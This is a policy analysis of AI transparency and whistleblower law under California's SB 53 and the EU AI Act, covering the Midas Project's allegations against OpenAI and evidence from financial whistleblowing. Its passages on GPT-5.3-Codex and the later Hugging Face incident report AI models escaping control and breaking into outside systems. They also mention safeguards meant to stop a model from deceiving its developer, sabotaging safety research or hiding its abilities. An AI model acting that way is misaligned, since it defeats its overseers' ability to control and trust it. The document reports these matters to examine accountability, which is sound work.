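Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must also write a Safety and Security Model Report, and normally give it to the AI Office by the time they put the model on the European market. The report must justify the release, explaining why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, what safety margin it used, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses for both the Californian and the European rules, commits it to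 writing such a justification.

The Model Report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, whereas California's summaries need not contain any. If a company reports that its model failed 95% of a set of hacking tasks, a sample might show that the model stopped because the test computer was set up wrongly, in which case the failures prove little about its ability. The AI Office can ask for more samples if the first five look odd.

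Signatories that used outside evaluators must attach the evaluators' reports, and all signatories must update the Model Report when its reasoning no longer holds. The public sees a summary at most. The Model Report is due only when the model goes on sale, so California's internal-use summary covers an earlier period that the European documents largely leave out.

Providers that have not signed the code, such as Meta, which refused in July 2025, don't have to write a Model Report, but they must still show that they meet the same legal duties. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the code and explain the differences, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information. The AI Office may learn similar facts about them, but it has to know what to ask for. The Commission can fine a company that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a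 formal request.

### The first allegation: GPT-5.3-Codex

A published framework lets outsiders do part of the supervisor's work. Many of its promises take the form "if a model reaches this level of ability, we will apply that safeguard". A reader can check in the system card whether the model reached that level and, if so, whether the company describes the safeguard.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made this comparison for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's newly released coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that this was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for ranking dangerous abilities. According to the Midas Project, a high rating required special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving the company, sabotaging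 safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI accepted that its framework's wording was ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it didn't look ambiguous to him.

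The model's system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also reported that simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that US government testers had seen the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. But the security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations, and OpenAI had no evidence that the model was inclined to sabotage research or escape. Readers could not settle the question from the card because OpenAI had no firm threshold for how much autonomy was too much.

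The card narrows the dispute by showing that OpenAI was monitoring how the model behaved inside the company, but not in real time. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the promise applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had probably not kept it.

The document that accompanied the model's release explained how OpenAI read the promise. SB 53 requires companies to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but OpenAI presented its reading as a clarification of what it had always meant. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. That complaint is fair even if OpenAI's reading is correct, because a promise is a weak check on a company that can decide what the promise means after seeing the test results.

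The argument resumed after the Hugging Face break-in. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were now that a model had clearly shown long-range autonomy. Other critics thought the models had reached "critical", the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. Johnston agreed with these critics but conceded that the framework's wording left room for dispute, because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

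It is also unclear whether the Preparedness Framework legally binds OpenAI. In her February article, Nolan describes OpenAI's safety commitments as binding under SB 53, but in July she calls the Preparedness Framework voluntary. The act penalises a company for breaking the framework it adopts to comply with the act. Since May, OpenAI has named a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as that framework, but it also writes that the two documents together describe its practices. A court might have to decide whether OpenAI can be penalised for breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, although a false statement about keeping that promise could still fall under the ban on false statements.

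### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next allegations concerned the newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the group accused OpenAI in September of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The framework sorts risks into four categories and rates how dangerous a model's abilities are in tiers from one to three. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September assigned no tiers and had no sections that matched the categories.

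OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. It said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices correspond to particular legal requirements. The table shows how much the two frameworks overlap.

| Risk category | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Nearest rating in the Preparedness Framework |
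|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | Cybersecurity, where "critical" closely matches tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Biological and chemical threats |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined yet | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | AI self-improvement, which covers part of the risk |

Readers lost little information about cyberattacks, since they could work out the tier from the other rating. They lost more about loss of control. The escapes that summer had made it the risk outsiders most wanted to know about, and the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it.

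Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what it had promised. In the framework, OpenAI says that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept a risk. If OpenAI did that review for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and its results. If it skipped the review, it may have broken its framework. OpenAI's best defence is probably that tiers were not yet practicable for some of these risks, so it didn't have to do the review or publish the summary. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right from the missing tiers alone, but a supervisor could find out by asking for the internal record of the decision to release the model.

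The Midas Project made its allegations less than two weeks after each of the February and September releases, but California has not said publicly whether it accepts either set. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state's November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies, but its caption cites older laws.

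Johnston has called the act's minimum requirements low, because a company can adopt any plan it likes as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. A state report in November recommended that California set baseline standards itself, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendation is not yet law. A common standard would make comparisons like Johnston's easier, because readers would not have to work out what each company meant by its own terms.

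### How much developers disclose

The Midas Project examined one company. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers more companies but with broader questions. For the 2025 edition, published shortly before SB 53 took effect, the researchers checked 13 developers against 100 indicators on topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the models. A developer earned a point for each indicator it satisfied.

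The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The big frontier developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little incentive to lead.

The average may have fallen partly because the researchers added new questions to the index and scored some companies for the first time. The index also measures openness in general, so a company could gain points for publishing details of its training data while revealing little about catastrophic risk. A high score also doesn't mean that the tests behind a disclosure were good. To find out how well SB 53's documents work, someone would need to check whether a company's next system card accounts for each promise in its framework. The same check across all large developers would show whether OpenAI's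 missing tiers were unusual.

### Does disclosure have a poor record?

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, from January 2026, argues that SB 53 lets companies describe their precautions when it should make them prove they work. It points to disclosure rules in other fields, noting that financial reporting did not prevent the 2008 crash, environmental impact statements have not stopped ecological damage, and nutrition labels have not solved obesity.

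These examples show that disclosure can't solve a large problem alone. They are weak evidence about whether it helps, because nobody knows how bad those problems would have become without it. A better reason to doubt disclosure is that it relies on someone to react. A shopper who reads a nutrition label can put the packet back, but a customer of the water utility can't avoid the danger from an AI agent, however well informed she is. Disclosure about AI therefore depends more on officials than food labelling does.

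It also matters who produces the information. Under SB 53, the company runs the tests, decides what the results mean and writes the summary. Restaurants in Los Angeles, by contrast, have to display a hygiene grade that a county inspector awards.

The Stanford article's most persuasive argument is that disclosure changes conduct only if the law attaches consequences to what companies disclose. Under SB 53, a company could publish alarming test results and still release the model if its own framework allowed it. Investors and customers might object, but they might also be impressed, since a model that is good at hacking is often good at programming too.

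Singer and colleagues judge the act by the evidence it generates for later policy, so by their measure it could succeed even if its documents never stopped a release. The dispute over OpenAI lends their view some support. Legislators can now see from public documents that a company may keep two overlapping frameworks and that a safeguard may depend on an ability the company has no robust way to measure. They could fix both problems in an amendment.

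Another argument for disclosure is that it creates legal exposure. The Attorney General can enforce a company's written promises, and someone can prove its claims false. In principle, this gives the company's lawyers a reason to insist that the safety team follow the framework. They could also insist on a vaguer framework, and phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable" already give OpenAI considerable discretion. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger, because the courts have not shown how strictly they will read these promises.

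### Risks that nobody at the company looked for

Even a complete and honest report covers only what the company examined. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the duty under SB 53 as publishing the results of the risk assessments that companies conduct. SB 53 does not name any tests that they must run. If a company never checks whether its AI agents can persuade people to help them, it has no result to publish, and its transparency report can still be accurate.

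A test can also stop too early. The government testers of GPT-5.3-Codex were still getting new results after tens of hours, so a one-hour test could have made the model look much less capable. OpenAI's framework allows for this by treating any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound. But a reader who sees only a score summary can't judge how thoroughly the company tested the model. An independent auditor could repeat the tests, but would also have to think of tests the company left out.

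Readers can find some gaps by comparing companies' reports. If two developers test for a risk and a third doesn't mention it, the supervisor can ask the third why. This doesn't work when the whole industry has overlooked the same risk. Companies also admit some gaps. OpenAI writes that it is at an early stage in assessing harmful manipulation, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

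In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, published in February, OpenAI wrote that its cybersecurity work had focused mainly on people using the model to attack others, which it considered the most immediate danger. It added that the model's use inside the company was becoming a concern too, and that it was speeding up its work on monitoring. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests, without a human attacker. An official could have read the card in February and asked how the monitoring work was going. SB 53 did not require any official to read it, and did not give the state the power to make OpenAI finish the work before running the test.

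## Whom the whistleblower rules protect, and for saying what

Employees often know things that a company leaves out of its reports, such as that it skipped a promised test before a release. If they tell the state, they can lose their job and, at an AI company, a lot of equity. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after media coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signers feared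 were not yet illegal.

SB 53 protects certain employees who warn of a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. It also made some safety failures illegal, so section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, a whistleblower statute that covers employees in every industry, protects employees who report them. Much of the criticism of SB 53 overlooks this second protection.

### Who is a covered employee

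SB 53 gives its own protections to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon clearly qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the term much less clear beyond such cases. On a broad reading, it includes anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the act's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition of an incident. On a narrow reading, it includes only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. Unless a court settles the question, employees outside the clear cases can't be sure these protections cover them.

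Contractors and outside board members do not qualify on either reading. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In a December 2025 investigation, the San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower wording to amendments made in early September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the paper that AI companies had warned of bad publicity and exposed trade secrets.

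The Institute for Law & AI sees one advantage in the smaller group, since people who work on these risks can probably judge them best. That is a good reason for officials to take their warnings more seriously, but a weaker reason to let a company fire someone else for giving a warning.

### What covered employees can report, and to whom

To be protected, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable.

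The danger a whistleblower warns of has to meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a danger to 49 people would fall short. A danger to hundreds might also fall short if they would die at different times and places, because the definition requires a single incident. A cyberattack can count if a model carries it out by itself, but not if a person directs the model to do it, however large the damage.

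The employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The term fairly clearly means California's Attorney General, because the act also requires the Attorney General to send reports to California's legislature, and the US Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway. It is still unclear whether a member of Congress counts. The act does not explicitly protect an employee who goes to a journalist, even when the danger is imminent.

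It isn't clear what the state would do with a warning about a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI writes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene then. The state might bring a public nuisance claim, like Attorney General Rob Bonta's pending claim against OpenAI.

SB 53 also does not require the Attorney General to investigate a covered employee's report or to tell the employee the outcome. Covered employees may use his existing whistleblower hotline, which refers calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation, according to Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice*. From 1 January 2027, he must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the covered employees' reports he has reviewed. The annual report does not have to cover reports from other staff, so legislators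 may see only part of what insiders have told the state.

### The anonymous internal channel

Large developers must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report problems anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who made a report every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. So a board that normally hears about safety from the chief executive would also hear from the safety staff.

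Anyone acting in good faith may use the channel, but the ban on retaliation protects only people who had reasonable cause, which is harder to show. Suppose a researcher suspects from a colleague's remark that someone has altered test results, and reports it anonymously. If she is sincere, she has used the channel properly. But if the company identifies and dismisses her, a court could find that one remark did not give her reasonable cause, and she would lose her claim under SB 53.

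The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies could often identify who sent a report, especially if only a few people have access to the channel. The act does not forbid companies to try, and it does not specify who should run the channel. A company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

### Silencing contracts and retaliation

SB 53 prohibits any rule or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure the act protects, and any contract that prevents one from using section 1102.5. So a non-disparagement agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused could not lawfully stop a covered employee from telling the Attorney General that the company had broken its safety framework. SB 53 would still let the company forbid that employee to criticise it in public.

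The San Francisco Public Press objects that the act does not mention companies taking back equity. Even without such a provision, a company that cancelled someone's shares because of a protected report would probably be retaliating, which the act forbids. The Public Press also reads a clause on falling share prices as a limit on what a whistleblower could recover. The clause more plausibly belongs to the definition of catastrophic risk, where it prevents a stock market loss from counting towards the $1 billion in damage.

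An employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company without waiting for the Attorney General, as the National Law Review notes. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway for legitimate reasons. If it dismissed a researcher two weeks after her report and blamed budget cuts, a list of redundancies drawn up before the report would help its case much more than one drawn up afterwards.

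Disputes over motive are common enough for SB 53's rule on proof to matter. Sayidali and colleagues mention a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns, and she denies the reason it gave. The rule might not have helped her, though, because risks to children from a product are not catastrophic risks as the act defines them.

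A court can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. Before issuing the order, the court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. Employees who win can recover their legal fees.

Luskin objects that SB 53 does not specify back pay or damages. The Institute for Law & AI reads the act as extending the Labor Code's existing remedies. Under section 1102.5, those include damages, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022). Luskin's objection is strongest when an employee has reported a danger but no violation, because then only SB 53's own provisions apply.

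The fixed penalty for retaliation, at most $10,000 per violation, is too small to deter a large developer. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much about every ten minutes. Damages, legal fees and bad publicity would probably deter it more.

### What section 1102.5 adds

Section 1102.5, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects any employee who reports information that they have reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of state or federal law. The employee can report it to any government or law enforcement agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate. The section also bars a company from retaliating against someone it suspects of reporting, or against an employee who refuses to take part in a violation.

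Because SB 53 makes safety frameworks binding, a company that breaks its framework violates a state statute. The act also expressly preserves the right of employees outside its definition of "covered employee" to report violations of the act. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, any employee can therefore report a broken framework, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, a missing transparency report or a critical safety incident the company failed to disclose.

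In the hypothetical case of the broken monitor, an engineer who maintains the logging software and finds the gap in March may not be a covered employee. She could still report the breach of the framework to the Attorney General or Cal OES without showing that anyone was in danger.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 does not protect whistleblowers' relatives. In many San Francisco-area couples, both partners work in AI, so an employee may worry that reporting a problem could also endanger a spouse's job. Section 1102.5 does forbid retaliation against an employee for being related to a whistleblower, as long as the whistleblower's report concerned a violation of the law.

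Section 1102.5, however, does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for breaching trade secret confidentiality, and an AI company could argue that its test methods and results are trade secrets. SB 53's provisions for covered employees contain no such exception. An engineer who relies on section 1102.5 would take less risk by telling officials that the company skipped a test than by sending them the test files.

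The protection also depends on what the company has promised, because a vague framework makes it harder for an employee to show reasonable cause to believe that the company has breached it. But the reasonable-cause standard helps employees where the wording is ambiguous. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI employee who read the framework as the Midas Project did would probably have had reasonable cause to report a breach, even if a court later accepted OpenAI's reading.

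### How much of the criticism survives

Senator Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he thought SB 53 applied "before or after" harm, and the text supports him. The paper nevertheless reported that the act protects employees only if a safety problem has already killed or injured someone, or if they correctly predict a catastrophe. Its comparison with other laws lists SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. This confuses two parts of the act, because the list of critical safety incidents, most of which require harm, helps determine who is a covered employee but does not limit what that employee can report.

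Luskin is similarly concerned that harm has to occur before anyone can report it. She also finds it unclear what the act means by preserving the rights of other employees. Section 1102.5 makes the meaning clear enough for reports of violations, which need not involve 50 deaths or any danger.

The criticism is much stronger for dangers that are serious but legal. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government. Under California's rules, a covered employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe as the act defines it. Any other employee would have needed to point to a violation, such as the company breaking a promise in its framework. Otherwise, neither statute would have stopped OpenAI from firing the employee. Luskin notes that California's courts also allow claims over dismissals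 that violate public policy, which might have helped, but few people would risk their job on such a claim without a lawyer's advice.

Other whistleblower laws have a lower threshold than California's. According to the San Francisco Public Press, federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard. New York's general whistleblower law, which the state will also rely on for AI companies, protects employees who reasonably believe there is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. According to the Institute for Law & AI, significant harm to one person can be enough under that law. Lawmakers could therefore have lowered California's threshold by using an existing standard.

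### The EU's whistleblower directive

The EU protects a wider group of people. Directive 2019/1937, its general whistleblower law, has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive lists contractors, suppliers, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former workers among the people it protects, along with a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Whistleblowers need reasonable cause to believe that their information is true and reveals a breach. If an employer treats them badly after they report, it has to prove that the report was not the reason.

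People can choose among several routes:

- **Internal:** Companies with at least 50 employees must have a reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.
- **External:** National authorities must also respond within three months, or six in exceptional cases. A whistleblower can go straight to them without reporting to the company first.
- **Public:** The directive protects someone who goes to the press if earlier reports did not lead to proper action. It also does so if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that the authorities would expose them to retaliation or are colluding with the company.

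SB 53 has no equivalent to the public route. Member states have implemented that route differently, though, and Koivula and Koch describe it as a last resort.

The directive has no threshold of deaths or damage, but it does require a suspected breach of EU law. Article 55's general duty to mitigate systemic risks makes this requirement easier to meet for AI, because an employee who believes that a serious risk has no adequate safeguard can reasonably describe it as a breach of that duty. California has no such duty, so whistleblowers there depend heavily on the company's own promises.

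Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the EU whistleblower directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. In a 2024 review, the European Commission found weaknesses in several countries' laws implementing the directive. Whistleblowers can disclose trade secrets only if doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

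In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online reporting tool for people with a professional connection to AI providers. According to the European Commission, they can report anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the case, and gives feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

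The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI)'s *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) states that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying details with third parties. AIWI advised the AI Office on the channel's policies and acknowledges that it cannot check how well the safeguards work in practice. The channel also accepts concerns about activities that could endanger health or public trust, so an insider can report without identifying an exact legal breach.

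Other complainants have less protection. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, but they have to give their names. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, a provider facing a complaint can get access to the file to defend itself. A small company might hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on.

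Employees may be legally safer reporting to a national authority than reporting anonymously to the AI Office. Koivula and Koch, writing before the AI Office's reporting tool existed, expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could then refer the case to the EU.

### Staff employed outside the EU

The directive protects people whose working relationship is governed by EU law, regardless of their citizenship or where they live. Someone working in California under an Irish contract could therefore qualify, but a colleague in the same office with a Californian contract would not.

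This leaves out many of the people who know most, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. AIWI confirms that employees there can use the AI Office's tool but get no EU protection against retaliation. California's laws do little to make up for this. SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General and federal authorities, but not to the AI Office. Section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation of American law, so a breach of the EU AI Act is not enough by itself. If the same conduct also broke SB 53, the employee would still have to persuade a court that the AI Office counts as a "government agency" under Section 1102.5.

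A Californian who writes to the AI Office therefore relies mainly on staying anonymous. AIWI also mentions the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which may protect someone whose information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. Using it requires a separate procedure, and it would not suit most safety concerns.

### Three people and a skipped test

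Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can break out of a closed computer system. The team falls behind schedule, a manager cancels the test, and the company releases the model in California and Europe. A safety researcher, a security engineer and an outside contractor each find out.

The table shows whether California's whistleblower statutes would protect each of them for telling the Attorney General. It also covers two variations in which the company never promised the test and broke no other law by skipping it, to show how much protection depends on the framework.

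| | The framework promised the test | No promise, but catastrophic danger | No promise, and a smaller danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Yes | Yes | No |
| Security engineer | Yes | Only if he is a covered employee | No |
| Independent contractor | No | No | No |

The researcher assesses catastrophic risks, so she is a covered employee. She can report the broken promise to the Attorney General, to her manager or through the anonymous channel. If she has reasonable cause to think that the model poses a catastrophic danger, she can report that whether or not the company promised the test.

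The engineer secures the company's networks and stored model weights, and may be a covered employee. If he reports the skipped test as a breach of the framework, section 1102.5 protects him whether or not he is one. If he writes only that the model seems dangerous, he needs to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe. The two messages could describe the same facts, so a clear notice of employees' rights, or an hour with a lawyer, could make a large difference to whether he is protected.

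The contractor is an expert whom the company pays to find flaws in its models by attacking them. Neither California statute protects her if she is self-employed. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee.

She may also be better protected if a staffing agency supplied her, because Section 1102.5 binds "client employers", which CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections* describes as companies that contract for labour, for example through such agencies. If an independent testing firm employs her, the section should stop that firm from punishing her, since the violation she reports does not have to be her own employer's. It would not stop the AI company from ending its contract with the firm, and a firm with only a few large customers might prefer her to stay quiet.

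Under contracts governed by EU law, all three would have much the same protection. The AI Act does not mention this test, but Article 55 requires the company to evaluate its model, and the skipped test gives them reasonable cause to suspect that its evaluation was inadequate. They could report internally, to a national authority or to the AI Office, but could go to the press only under the directive's extra conditions. If the company had kept the model for internal use, the directive's protection would be less certain for all three.

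### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill before Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would remove most of the differences between the three in California. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would set no minimum number of deaths and would not require a legal violation. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades. The bill would also prevent companies from using arbitration clauses signed before a dispute to keep retaliation cases out of court. Luskin points out that SB 53 permits such clauses.

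In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The amendment covers contractors as well as employees, so it would protect the independent tester in the example for reporting a specific and substantial danger, even if the framework had never mentioned the test. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

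All of these were still proposals in late August 2026. According to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026), Democrats take over the majority in Congress in January 2027. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

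## Whether whistleblowers inform regulators in time

Legal protection for whistleblowers helps a supervisor only if employees use it to report problems early, and to someone who acts on what they say. The AI laws are too new to show whether this happens, so the best evidence comes from finance.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied how frauds at large American companies came to light. They started with joint shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 against companies with at least $750 million in assets. To remove frivolous claims, they excluded suits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read roughly 800 news articles on each to find out who had set events in motion. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower.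 At Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee famous for her warnings.

Employees revealed 17% of the frauds that the company did not reveal itself. The media and industry regulators each revealed 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties because they had spoken up.

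Rewards seem to have encouraged employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who reveal a fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so employees in that industry have a better chance of a reward. They exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues checked whether employees in regulated industries were generally more likely to speak up, and whether healthcare companies had fewer layers of management to hide a fraud from staff. Neither explained the gap. Healthcare also had a lower share of frivolous suits, which counts against the fear that rewards attract baseless claims. But the study includes only 27 employee whistleblowers, so a few cases could change the percentages considerably.

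Protecting whistleblowers without rewarding them had no visible effect. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened protection against retaliation at listed companies in 2002, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues suggest that a right to keep one's job helps little if colleagues shun the whistleblower or the employer goes bankrupt when the fraud comes out. The fall doesn't show that fewer employees spoke up, because the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% in the same period, which would have reduced the employees' share even if they had exposed as many frauds as before.

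### The frauds nobody exposed

All these percentages describe frauds that were discovered. They can show that employees expose more frauds than auditors do, but they provide no direct evidence about cases in which employees knew and kept quiet.

After Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed, its other clients had to hire new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them with unusual suspicion. These companies had seemed no more prone to fraud than others before the scandal, so the additional frauds that emerged indicate how many normally stay hidden. On that evidence, at most about a third of frauds at large American companies come to light in ordinary times. If employees reveal 17% of detected frauds, they expose roughly one in twenty of all frauds.

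*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries from 1978 to 2020. At least 67% first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. Half told someone inside the organisation first, but more than 80% had gone outside it by their last report. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, and mostly famous ones. People who waited longer, or whom everyone ignored, are less likely to appear on such lists, which limits what the sample can show about timing.

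A year is fairly quick for fraud, which typically lasted about three years in the cases with a known end date, but it could be far too slow for an AI company. In the invented water utility case, the poisoning comes only six months after the monitor breaks. An employee who noticed the gap in March, spent the summer trying to persuade her managers and wrote to the state in October would count as a prompt whistleblower by this sample's standards.

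### What internal hotlines can prevent

Many warnings never need to reach a regulator, because the company can fix the problem itself. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, using records from the firm that ran their hotlines. Companies with more reports later faced fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and paid less in those they did face. In an earlier version of the study, summarised in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), companies whose hotline use was well above average (by one standard deviation) had 6.9% fewer lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

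The likely explanation is that managers who hear about a problem early can deal with it before it grows. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and get into less trouble, in which case the hotline would be only part of the reason. More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, while 8.1% were about workplace safety and only 0.7% about accounting. The results are therefore better evidence about ordinary workplace complaints than about rare, technical dangers.

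### Whether paying for tips deters fraud

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a reward programme at the SEC. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. The programme could reduce fraud even where nobody sends a tip, because managers would have to worry about being reported.

The effect of Dodd-Frank's whistleblower rewards on fraud is hard to measure because the law applied to every listed company at almost the same time. Before Dodd-Frank, however, some states already paid people who exposed fraud against the state, which could include accounting fraud at a company whose shares the state's pension fund owned. Dodd-Frank changed less for the companies in those funds, so Berger and Lee compared them with companies that faced paid whistleblowers for the first time in 2011. The estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to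 22% at the newly exposed companies, relative to the others. The state laws had also had an effect, which was larger where the rewards were more generous.

Berger and Lee avoided much of the selection problem by using the F-score, which estimates from a company's accounts how likely managers are to have manipulated them. The score does not depend on anyone exposing a fraud. But it detects suspicious patterns, and managers might learn to avoid those patterns without becoming more honest.

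Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, also found less financial reporting fraud after the programme began. They attribute the fall to better internal whistleblowing systems and more capable audit committee members. If they are right, part of the benefit came from companies looking for their own problems before an employee could report them to the government for a reward.

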